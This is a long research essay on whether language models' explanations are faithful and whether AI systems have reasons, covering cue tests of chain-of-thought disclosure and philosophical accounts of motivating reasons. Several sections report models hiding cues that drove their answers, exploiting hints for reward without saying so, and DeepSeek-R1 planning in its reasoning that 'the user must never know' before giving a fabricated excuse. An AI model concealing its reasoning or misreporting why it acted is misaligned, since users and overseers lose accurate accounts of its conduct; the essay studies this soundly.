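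Chua and Evans had no access to the real reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. Its scores favored the responses that left out the cue's influence, for every model and cue they tested. This is indirect evidence, since a real reward model might score differently.

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, so models are not penalized for admitting something awkward. Chua and Evans suggest that such admissions may even help, because writing a consideration down lets the model weigh it. But a model that exploits a hint gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that when this kind of training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

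### The cue test

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so in the standard test they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They keep the cases where the model switches to that option. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the model's text acknowledges the cue.

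Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as suggested answers or examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention these features in their chains of thought. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5, came before reasoning models, which do better. The table gives results from three later studies.

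| Study | Model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, six kinds of cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, professor cue | DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young, five kinds of cue | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is 39%, 59% or 75% depending on the study, so it can't depend on the model alone. Young gives several likely reasons why his result differs from Chen's: his cues were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. Comparisons within one study are safer. Young tested 12 models on 498 questions and found almost no relation between a model's size and its disclosure rate.

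The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on how researchers classify the text. Young classified the same responses with two methods. The first searched for keywords and consulted a panel of language models only when it found none. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the professor cue, the first method counted 97.3% of the responses as acknowledgements and the second only 53.9%. The models being tested evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often argued for the answer as if his opinion had made no difference.

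Models acknowledge some cues much less often than others. In Young's study, they acknowledged 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the models that Chua and Evans tested rarely or never acknowledged the influence. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, a model's text is least informative about influences that nobody would object to.

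The test has a small error that makes models look worse than they are. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1–5% of the time for other reasons, such as chance, while the cues changed them about 10–30% of the time. So in some of the cases counted against a model, the cue had no effect and the explanation correctly left it out. These cases are too few to explain a disclosure rate as low as 7%.

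### The reasoning and the visible answer

Many people who use a reasoning model see only its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers of 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading cue. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of responses, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did.

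This is weak evidence of concealment. The prompts asked the model to select one option, so a short answer without an explanation was reasonable. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a model might use without referring to the cue. Young suggests that the gap comes from training, not intentional deception. But someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the cases in which the cue appears anywhere in the model's output. Developers now generally treat chains of thought as useful for detecting misbehaviour but not as complete or reliably faithful accounts of how a model reached its answer.

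Hao and colleagues did ask for an explanation. After a model had produced a list without Einstein, they asked why it hadn't mentioned him, and sorted the replies into three classes:

- A disclosing reply gives the inserted reason and presents it as the model's own.
- A fabricated reply gives a specific but different reason, for example that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century.
- An evasive reply gives no specific reason, for example that there are many great scientists to choose from.

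| Model | Disclosing, plausible reason | Disclosing, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 93.6% of a sample of 500. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the criterion for disclosure was strict. The denominator may also be too large. Hao and colleagues count 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every altered chain of thought, but DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in 43.6% of its lists when the reason was plausible. If the reported rate includes those lists, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the cases where the item was missing. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons to only about 7%.

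In one conversation that Hao and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the follow-up reply mentions the inserted motive, outlines an academic excuse and includes the line "the user must never know". The reply cites the dates of Einstein's work. Anyone who read the reasoning would have learned the cause. But the conversation began with an instruction that the user could not see the reasoning without the model's permission, which may have made the model more likely to keep it private.

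DeepSeek-R1's explanation also depended on where the researchers inserted the text. When they put an order to omit Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the model wrote that the user had told it to leave him out. When they put the order in the model's reasoning, it wrote that it had emphasised other aspects of importance. The model could therefore give the cause of the omission when that was an acceptable answer.

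### Reports that can be checked

Other results are more encouraging. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to make choices according to numerical weights, and found that the models could report those weights. An invented version of the loan task shows why such a result is informative. Suppose a model learns to score borrowers by

score = 0.6 × steady income + 0.3 × low debt − 0.4 × long residence

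A model might write that a long residence counts against a borrower, somewhat more strongly than low debt counts in their favour. Common knowledge about lending would not lead to this explanation, because it would probably suggest that a long residence helps. Researchers can check the explanation by changing the length of residence in many applications and measuring the effect on the model's choices.

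The refused applicant would have learned from a correct report of this kind that her long residence counted against her. The lender's letter was wrong about this. Such a report describes a policy across many decisions, not the steps behind any one of them.

Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations. Such training can address the problem with ordinary objectives, provided someone can measure what the explanation should match. If an experiment shows that a shorter residence would have reversed a refusal, an objective can reward an explanation that mentions residence over one that cites only debt. But the explanations can then be only as accurate as the measurements. A model might also learn to describe the kinds of computation that researchers measured and remain unreliable about the rest.

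A different solution is to get the answer by carrying out the stated steps. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young describes, a language model translates a question into a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer got the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. The method also doesn't suit questions that can't be translated into code.

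### Explanations as an aid to prediction

An explanation should also help someone anticipate what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this as a common test for explanations of different kinds. A model answered a question about a passage of text. A second language model, the predictor, then had to predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer. The measure was

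Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The researchers compared the model's own explanations with attributions written as sentences. To get the attributions, they altered the passage to see which parts most influenced the answer. They then either named the most influential sentence or word in a fixed template, or had a language model rewrite the result more fluently. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

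| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The chain of thought helped most, much more than a rationale the same model wrote after answering. Fluent rewriting added little, which counts against judging explanations by how well they read.

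But much of the gain seems to come from the passage. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's chains of thought and asked it to predict the other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In one of their examples, the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine, and the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Llama's chain of thought includes the observation that the passage doesn't mention the eastern office. The predictor correctly predicts that the model will give no answer, but a careful reader of the passage could have predicted this without knowing anything about the model.

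The remaining gain, about 6 points for Llama, may reflect something specific to the model. But an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful, as a description of the second loan network does for the first. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model doesn't explain human choices just by predicting them accurately and giving plausible rationales, because it could predict a choice by one method and write a convincing story about it by another. The same could be true of a model that describes its own choices.

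### What an omission leaves open

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that when a cue changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the text alone can't establish that the model made up the explanation from the answer alone. Suppose an expert's opinion leads a model to choose B, and the model later writes that B fits the evidence best. The model may have started from B and looked for support. But the expert's opinion is still in the prompt, and it may have influenced which evidence the model cited, even if the explanation never mentions the expert.

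The refused applicant would be equally badly informed in both cases, but an engineer might need a different remedy for each. If the computation behind the explanation already uses the cause, training might teach the model to name it, perhaps by bringing it into the J-space. Otherwise, training might only produce better guesses.

Examining a model's activations doesn't automatically settle whether its explanations are accurate. Hao and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B explained its omissions, its activations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy. The highest correlation among the listed items was 0.56, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the activations along that direction would change the explanations.

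Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for such evidence and applies it to explanations that small models wrote after answering. When told that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

The standard requires researchers to repeat each intervention with a control that resembles the original as closely as possible but carries no information about which cue the model saw. Only the difference counts as evidence:

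specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

An effect of 1 means the intervention changes the probabilities of the explanation's first word as much as replacing the cue would. The table shows how the standard applies to three common kinds of evidence.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another way to get the same result | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type and layer | 1.85 times the control's effect, where the standard required 2 |
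| Activations copied from the decision change the explanation | Any unfamiliar activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue | 0.194, against 0.189 for the control |
| A direction in the latent space predicts the cue | The explanation doesn't use that direction | A direction fitted after shuffling the cue labels | At most 0.0028, of which the control reproduced 61–76% |

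The last row shows how misleading a probe can be. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues, and removing it had a larger effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But removing a direction that the same procedure had fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of that effect, so little of it depended on the identity of the cue. The result therefore fails the standard, which requires the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

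A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard in one test. Replacing the cue's direction with its value under a different cue had an effect of 0.00047, and the controls had much smaller effects. However, the real intervention changed the activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, which might explain its larger effect.

Changing the cue while keeping the answer fixed also changed whether the two agreed, since the original cue matched the answer and the replacement contradicted it. An explanation could be sensitive to that disagreement without using the cue as the cause of the answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments leave open whether these explanations use the cue, because a failed intervention tests only one route through the network. A clearer test would need interventions and controls of equal size, and a way to change which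 option the expert named without changing whether the expert agreed with the answer.

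## Whether the system has reasons of its own

If someone did prove that an expert's opinion caused both a model's answer and the explanation it wrote afterwards, the opinion would be an explanatory reason for the answer, as oversleeping is for missing a lecture. To know whether the opinion was also the model's motivating reason, we need an account of what it is to base a decision on a consideration, and philosophers have offered two main kinds.

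### Davidson and Anscombe

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. On his account, people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes the café opposite sells it. Davidson's main argument concerns people who have more than one reason available. A minister who votes for a tax on sugary drinks may want to reduce child obesity and believe the tax will do so. He may also want his shares to rise and believe the tax will raise them. Either pair would make sense of his vote. If he voted for the sake of the shares, something has to make that true, and Davidson says it is true because the desire and belief about the shares caused the vote.

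A desire and belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, but he doesn't do it for a reason. Philosophers still disagree about how a desire and belief must cause an action to be the reason for it. Dispositional accounts, which belong to the same family, add that someone who treats a consideration as a reason tends to act on it in a range of circumstances, and to stop when they learn that it doesn't apply.

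Elizabeth Anscombe held in 1957 that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and that a good answer shows what the agent saw in the action. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose, his listeners still don't understand him. On interpretative accounts like hers, a reason explanation shows why the action seemed good to the agent. The agent can be mistaken, so someone who eats spinach for the iron has a motivating reason even if spinach is a poor source of iron.

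The loan network is a difficult case for both accounts. Davidson's requires the network to contain a belief and a desire. An interpretative account requires a standpoint from which refusing the applicant looks like a good idea, and it is hard to find such a standpoint in two hidden units that both output 0.

### The intentional stance

For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well and in detail, so he doesn't search for them inside the system. As Zerilli explains, Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. One can use physics, what its parts are designed to do, or the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent and asking what it ought to do, given the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. Dennett's favourite example is a chess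 computer. Nobody could predict its next move by calculating the currents in its circuits, but someone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect one of the best four.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that, on Dennett's intentional stance, being interpretable as having beliefs and desires is enough for having them only if the interpretation explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Without this restriction, the stance might seem to attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything, since Dennett has applied it to clams and thermostats.

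The loan network doesn't meet this condition. Its eight-row table already predicts every decision, and the intentional stance does worse. Someone who knew only that the network was supposed to pick out reliable borrowers would expect a long residence to help. After seeing the network approve (1,0,0), they would wrongly predict that it approves (1,0,1) too. They could correct this by attributing to the network a belief that a long residence cancels out a steady income when debt is high. But they could only learn this by reading the table, which predicts the decisions without any mention of beliefs.

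Zerilli has the more practical aim of finding explanations that let people judge whether a decision is justified. He argues that an explanation can often do this if it has something like belief-desire form and lets people predict the system's behaviour. He is willing to call something a belief if it plays the same part in predicting a machine as belief plays in predicting a person. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs, but he also denies that he is using the word as a mere metaphor.

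His main example is a network that uses 80 facts about each prisoner to assess the risk of reoffending. Those facts are among its "beliefs". The rest are generalisations that it picked up in training, which might include these two (the thresholds are Zerilli's illustrations):

IF offence seriousness > 8 AND age > 21 THEN high risk, ELSE low risk

IF behaved well THEN low risk, ELSE high risk

Anyone with these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with an offence of seriousness 7 will be classed as low risk. A few such rules can be enough even for a complex tool. In a study Zerilli cites, Dressel and Farid could predict the output of a real risk assessment tool from a person's age and number of previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables. The rules can also show that a decision is unjustified. If a tool associated Hispanic heritage, or a sibling's conviction for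 union picketing, with a high risk of crime, a prisoner who knew this rule could challenge the decision without knowing any of the weights.

However, the rules conflict for some prisoners. For a well-behaved 40-year-old whose offence has a seriousness of 9, the first rule gives high risk and the second gives low risk, so the explanation fails Zerilli's own test of prediction. Zerilli accepts that rules extracted to explain particular decisions may contradict each other in other cases.

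Zerilli also argues from parity. When a machine takes over a job from a person, it should meet the standards that people in that job had to meet, and we accept explanations in terms of beliefs and desires from officials whose brains we can't inspect. (Uwe Peters objects in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people, unlike these systems, regulate their own later decisions by the reasons they give.)

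This is a reasonable defence of short explanations, but it doesn't show that the network has reasons. Zerilli says that for justification it matters more that the stance works than why it works. In the prison example, the generalisations provide nearly all the explanation. "The system believes that people with picketing siblings reoffend" gives the prisoner no better grounds for complaint than "a sibling's conviction for picketing raises the score". Attributing a desire to the system adds even less. Zerilli concedes that a tool which reproduces the responses it was trained on can hardly want anything except to do what it does, though he thinks its purpose still helps people predict it.

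He also assumes that such systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take their "reasons" in good faith. That assumption is safe for a network that outputs a score, but not for a language model like DeepSeek-R1. In one conversation, its hidden reasoning contained a plan to keep the cause of an omission from the user, and its reply then gave a different cause.

### A manager who disagrees with the system

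Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend reason explanations on different grounds, starting from the need for someone to be morally responsible when an AI-supported decision wrongs a person. Developers often can't foresee a particular bad output, so Baum and colleagues argue that a human should make the final decision in most high-stakes cases. That person can be responsible only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.

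In one example, Herbert, a personnel manager, uses a system that ranks job applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and gender, and Herbert follows its recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April, but without an explanation of the ranking he can't know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination.

Baum and colleagues then change the case. Herbert has independently put April in his top three because of her grades from Yale, her work experience and a useful foreign language. The system puts her only in the top ten. It may be biased, but it may also have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons are good but not conclusive, and he can't weigh them against the system's ranking without knowing what it is based on, so his choice is arbitrary whichever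 way he decides. Baum and colleagues argue that this matters even if such disagreements are rare, because there would be no point in combining Herbert with the system if it only helped when the two agreed.

So Herbert needs to know which considerations led to the ranking, how much weight each had, and what role it played. He can then work out whether he and the system disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how that fact should affect the ranking. A counterfactual explanation may not tell him this. Suppose the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed Yale to admit her. The bribe might count against April as evidence of poor character, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for a Yale degree. Herbert may agree with one of these and not the other. In the published example, the bribe does both.

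The loan network has the same ambiguity. Among applicants with high debt, its score simplifies to

2·max(0, a − c) + max(0, c − a)

where a is a steady income and c a long residence. Each cancels the credit for the other. But a different network could compute

2a + c − 3·max(0, a + c − 1)

The second formula gives 2 points for income and 1 for residence, then subtracts 3 if the applicant has both. The two formulas always give these applicants the same score. If the refused applicant learned only that a shorter residence would have got her the loan, she couldn't tell which network had assessed her. She might want to dispute the two networks' decisions differently, since the first ignores her income and the second penalises the combination of income and residence.

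This matters for how Baum and colleagues propose to produce reason explanations. They accept that people usually cannot read reasons directly from a neural network, so they suggest building a simpler system that has explicit reasons and makes nearly the same recommendations for similar cases, much as LIME fits a simple model near one input. If the original system contains no reasoning, they would interpret its behaviour from outside. But a simpler system chosen to match the loan network's behaviour could have either structure. To find out which roles the inputs really play, someone would have to examine the hidden units.

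Baum and colleagues also use the word "reason" in a weaker sense than it may seem. On their "functional picture", a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain part in determining its output. The system needn't be aware of them or do any real reasoning. By this definition the loan network has motivating reasons, but it is then hard to see why one pixel couldn't be an image network's reason for a wrong label. Baum and colleagues could accept this, since they say that an explanation which mentions only irrelevant considerations is useful because it shows that the system is malfunctioning. Herbert would certainly want to know that, but he would be learning about a cause, and one could tell him about it without calling it a reason.

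### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues. He argues that neither family of views about motivating reasons allows them to say that explanation tools reveal a model's reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. On causal and dispositional views, having a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, in which the agent takes a consideration to count in favour of something. It is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.
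2. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and answer them accurately.
3. Interpretative views also assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise.
4. Black-box models, and the tools that explain them, don't meet these conditions.

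Graff concludes that explanation tools give kinds of explanation other than reasons, such as causal explanations. He warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much.

This argument seems right for the systems that Zerilli and Baum and colleagues have in mind. Suppose LIME gives the applicant's residence a coefficient of −1. She could ask why living in one place should count against her, but neither the coefficient nor the network contains an answer. A loan officer might try, well or badly, to show the policy in a favourable light by saying that people with money problems often can't afford to move.

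The first premise is the easiest to resist because it is a challenge, not a proof. A dispositionalist could say that taking a consideration to favour a decision is nothing more than having a set of tendencies. Someone who takes low debt to favour a loan leans towards approval when they learn that an applicant has low debt, gives it less weight on hearing that the figures are out of date, applies it to unfamiliar cases, and cites it when asked. The loan network has only the first tendency. For example, it accepts no input that could indicate that a figure is out of date. Graff's conclusion therefore holds for this network even if normative attitudes are just dispositions, but a system with all four tendencies would be harder to exclude.

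Another possible reply is that an explanation can give reasons that are not the system's own. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues against Inkeri Koskinen that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems. Scientists who learn which measurements led a system to its result might offer those measurements as their own reasons for accepting it. This is compatible with Graff's argument, since he denies only that the system had those reasons when it produced the output.

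Graff's article doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply. He repeats the objection in his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), as part of a broader Wittgensteinian argument that present and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life".

The dissertation also proposes a logic in which reasons are the premises of rules that allow exceptions. Both the premises and the rules have numerical values, which make it possible to add up competing reasons and to represent reasons that bear on other reasons. Graff sketches how a system could learn the values of the rules by gradient descent, as a neural network does. Such a system could give Herbert most of what he needs, including which considerations cancel which. But Graff still wouldn't say that the system acted for reasons, even though its designers would have built it to represent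 them.

### Asking a language model why

Language models can answer normative why-questions, or at least produce text that looks like an answer. If the lender's system were a language model, the applicant could ask it why a long residence counted against her, and it would probably answer. This addresses part of Graff's second premise. The other part is that the answer has to be accurate, and language models have a poor record on this. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the one when it had actually added the numbers another way. DeepSeek-R1 often explained Einstein's absence from a list with reasons unrelated to why it had left him out.

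The lender could test the model's answer. Suppose the answer is that people who can afford to move usually do, so a long residence suggests money problems. If that was the model's reason, information that undercuts it should change the decision. The lender could run the application again with a note that the applicant stayed because she inherited the house. It would also need a control run with an irrelevant note of similar length. If residence counts against her as much as before, the model wasn't using the reason it gave, even though somebody might have had that reason. If only the note about the house removes the effect, the model has one of the tendencies that go with treating a consideration as a reason. A single number for the influence of residence would not have revealed that tendency.

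There is already some evidence of this kind. Reflection training by Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5's bug reports more honest, mainly through its internal representations of words like "honestly". These considerations seem to have affected the decision, and they also count in favour of it. This is closer to Davidson's account than anything in the loan network. But words like "honestly" aren't beliefs or desires, and the result doesn't show whether they influenced the report in the right way, which was missing in the climber's case.

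The third premise, about recognisable concerns and beliefs, divides philosophers more sharply. Language agents combine a language model with components such as memory and planning. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that they have beliefs and desires according to every viable interpretationist theory and every viable "narrow" dispositional theory, meaning one that leaves out conscious experience. It accepts that some other theories would exclude language agents. For example, if a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, a system without consciousness can't have desires.

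*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and suggests that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent. It argues that an agent can do this without being especially intelligent or acting on its own initiative. It also asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

In the Einstein experiment, DeepSeek-R1 left items out more often for the absurd reason than for the plausible one, which suggests that it lacked reasons of its own. A person who cared about making a good list would presumably have been more suspicious. A system that takes up whatever reasons appear in its context is responding to reasons in a sense, but this doesn't show that it has concerns of its own that make some reasons matter. The experiment isn't decisive, because the inserted text was also an order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more steadily in the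 blackmail test.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that reasons do not guide a language model's outputs. One of his grounds is that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises how the model operates. But neuroscience might one day fully characterise how a brain operates, and people would still have reasons. A complete description of a system in one set of terms doesn't rule out a true description in another, which is why Dennett can take three stances towards the same chess computer.

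Keshet also argues that a model's apparent intentionality, or aboutness, derives from people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a related point about Grindrod's argument that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and those things. The survey replies that even if this is true, it leaves open whether the model does so intentionally. The word "debt" in a refusal letter could refer to the applicant's debt even if the system that produced the letter had no view about it.

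Keshet's third argument, that models don't own their outputs as commitments, is harder to answer. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes giving reasons as a social practice in which speakers take on commitments, can lose their entitlement to them by saying something incompatible, and must then retract or repair what they said. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses this standard to ask whether a short answer from Claude Sonnet, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, gives reasons or only looks as if it does.

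Suppose the lender's model tells one applicant that length of residence never matters, then refuses another because of her long residence. If it made both claims in one conversation, someone could point out the contradiction and the model might withdraw one of them. But the model handles the second application without any record of the first unless somebody supplies it. A loan officer who contradicted herself this way would have to explain why. The lender could be held to what its system wrote, but then the commitment would belong to the lender and not the model.

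Some philosophers think that asking for reasons is a mistake. In a short note, Stephen Downes quotes Elanor Taylor's view that asking for reasons treats the source of the decision as a rational being like oneself, though he remarks that people don't work that way either. Taylor compares it to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on one's car. The comparison suits the loan network well but a language model less well, because telling a tree about the car won't affect the branch, whereas telling the model about the inherited house might change its decision.

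*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports the sceptics' view that current systems cannot act for reasons "rather than merely in accordance with them". The loan network acts in accordance with a good reason when it refuses people with high debt and no steady income. A language model would be doing more than that if it passed tests like the one with the inherited house across many considerations, and its answers matched the results. Whether this would be enough depends on whether acting for a reason also requires consciousness, or a life in which the outcome matters, which no experiment on the model's decisions can settle.

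### Logging beliefs and goals

If a system does have something like beliefs and goals, researchers might be able to find them inside it, as David Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most methods for examining a network look for concepts, such as low debt. Chalmers wants to interpret systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards complete claims, such as believing that the applicant's debt is high or wanting the lender to avoid losses. The difference matters because a single word such as "debt" in a readout doesn't specify a reason.

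Chalmers sets researchers the goal of building a thought logging system. It would take facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, as input and would output a list of the AI system's current attitudes as they change over time. He also describes two extensions. Reason logging would record the reasons behind the attitudes, and might help ordinary people most. An entry for the refused applicant might read: "Judges that she is unlikely to repay, because she has lived at her address for a long time." Mechanism logging would record the internal processes responsible for the attitudes, which would be more useful to scientists.

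Nobody can yet build such a logger. Chalmers calls the project highly nontrivial and points out that even for people we have only piecemeal methods, based mostly on behaviour. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside an AI system, which they can't do with a person.

A more basic difficulty is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the lender's language model refuses long-term residents more often than others. It might have the goal of lending only to people who will repay and the belief that long-term residents default. Or it might have no such belief and favour people who have recently moved. A logger would have to record one or the other. To help tell them apart, the lender could add to a refused application a guarantor who will certainly cover the debt. A model with the first combination should now approve the applicant,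 while one with the second should still refuse her. But if the model still refuses her, one can always save the first interpretation by adding another belief, such as that guarantors are unreliable. If several complete interpretations fit everything the system does and everything inside it, there may be no fact about which belief or desire it has, and a log would partly reflect the choices of whoever designed the logger.

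The two families of views differ about how serious this is. Interpretative theorists hold that a system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation assigns to it, so if two interpretations tie, there is no fact about which is correct. Davidson's account of reasons applies only if there is a fact about which belief and desire caused the decision, as there is for the minister with shares.

### Reasons as vectors

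Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer their method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat neurons as epistemic reasons, which are reasons for believing something rather than for doing something. Dark clouds, for example, are a reason to believe it will rain. A reason can favour several propositions at once with different strengths, which suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

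The method starts with a set of sample situations, such as images with their correct labels. A researcher runs the network on each one and records the activation of a given neuron. The resulting list is the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition is identified with the set of situations in which it is true. To find out how strongly the neuron favours a proposition A, the researcher starts with a probability for each situation, multiplies it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Situations in which the neuron is more active become more probable. The strength is then

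strength = ½ · log( posterior odds of A / prior odds of A )

where the odds of A are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false.

A neuron might have activations of 1, 1, −1 and −1 in four equally likely situations, with A true in only the first two. The prior odds of A are then 1. The update gives the first two situations weights of e each and the last two weights of 1/e each, so the posterior odds are 2e ÷ (2/e) = e². Half the natural logarithm of e² is 1, so the neuron favours A with a strength of 1. The probability of A rises from 50% to about 88%. If A were true in the first and third situations instead, the odds would not change and the strength would be 0.

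For a group of neurons, the researcher first adds up their vectors. The table below applies the method to the loan network, with all eight applicants equally likely. The last row is for h3, the spare unit for long residence.

| Unit | Low debt | Steady income | Long residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +0.44 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| h2 | +0.44 | −0.44 | +0.44 |
| h1 and h2 together | +0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 (unused) | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |

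The first two rows describe the units well. The unit h1, for which lenders have no word, is evidence of low debt, a steady income and a short residence. But the method gives the highest strength for long residence to h3, which never affects a decision. The two units that produce the decisions have a combined strength of 0 for long residence, although long residence is why the refused applicant didn't get her loan. The strengths show what an activation is evidence of in the chosen sample, regardless of what later layers do with it.

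Hornischer and Leitgeb tested whether a network uses its neurons as the strengths suggest by changing the neurons' activations. They trained LeNet, a classic image network, to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, and calculated the strengths from 1,024 test images. In one test, they gave the network images of a digit and picked the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that most strongly counted against that digit. They replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.5 and a normal activation of −1 would go to 3.5. For every digit except 1, the network then predicted a different digit in 100% of cases.

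In a harder test, they tried to turn predictions towards a chosen digit by setting the 20 neurons that most strongly favoured it to m − 5a. They report a success rate of roughly 60% for all digits except 3, 4 and 9, though they later say that six of the ten digits were below 60%. The harder test is much better evidence because a large enough disturbance will often make a network give a wrong answer, whichever neurons it affects, but it would produce one particular wrong answer 60% of the time only if those neurons were involved in predicting that digit.

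They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The main intervention changed the five positions in its last layer that most strongly favoured the correct answer, which reversed 97.9% of its correct positive verdicts and 98.6% of its correct negative ones. These rates are impressive, but the last layer is only one step from the output. Interventions there can show that a position helps to determine the verdict, but they show little about what in the review led to it.

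So the strengths can pick out neurons that matter to the output, at least in these networks, but it doesn't follow that those neurons are the network's reasons. When Hornischer and Leitgeb introduce epistemic reasons, they describe having a reason as an attitude that makes the agent who holds it more confident of something. In their method, the researcher chooses the situations, the propositions and the initial probabilities. The updated probabilities are those of an observer who uses the neuron's record as evidence, and the network doesn't calculate them. In much the same way, a thermometer gives a doctor a reason to believe that a patient has a fever without having that reason itself.

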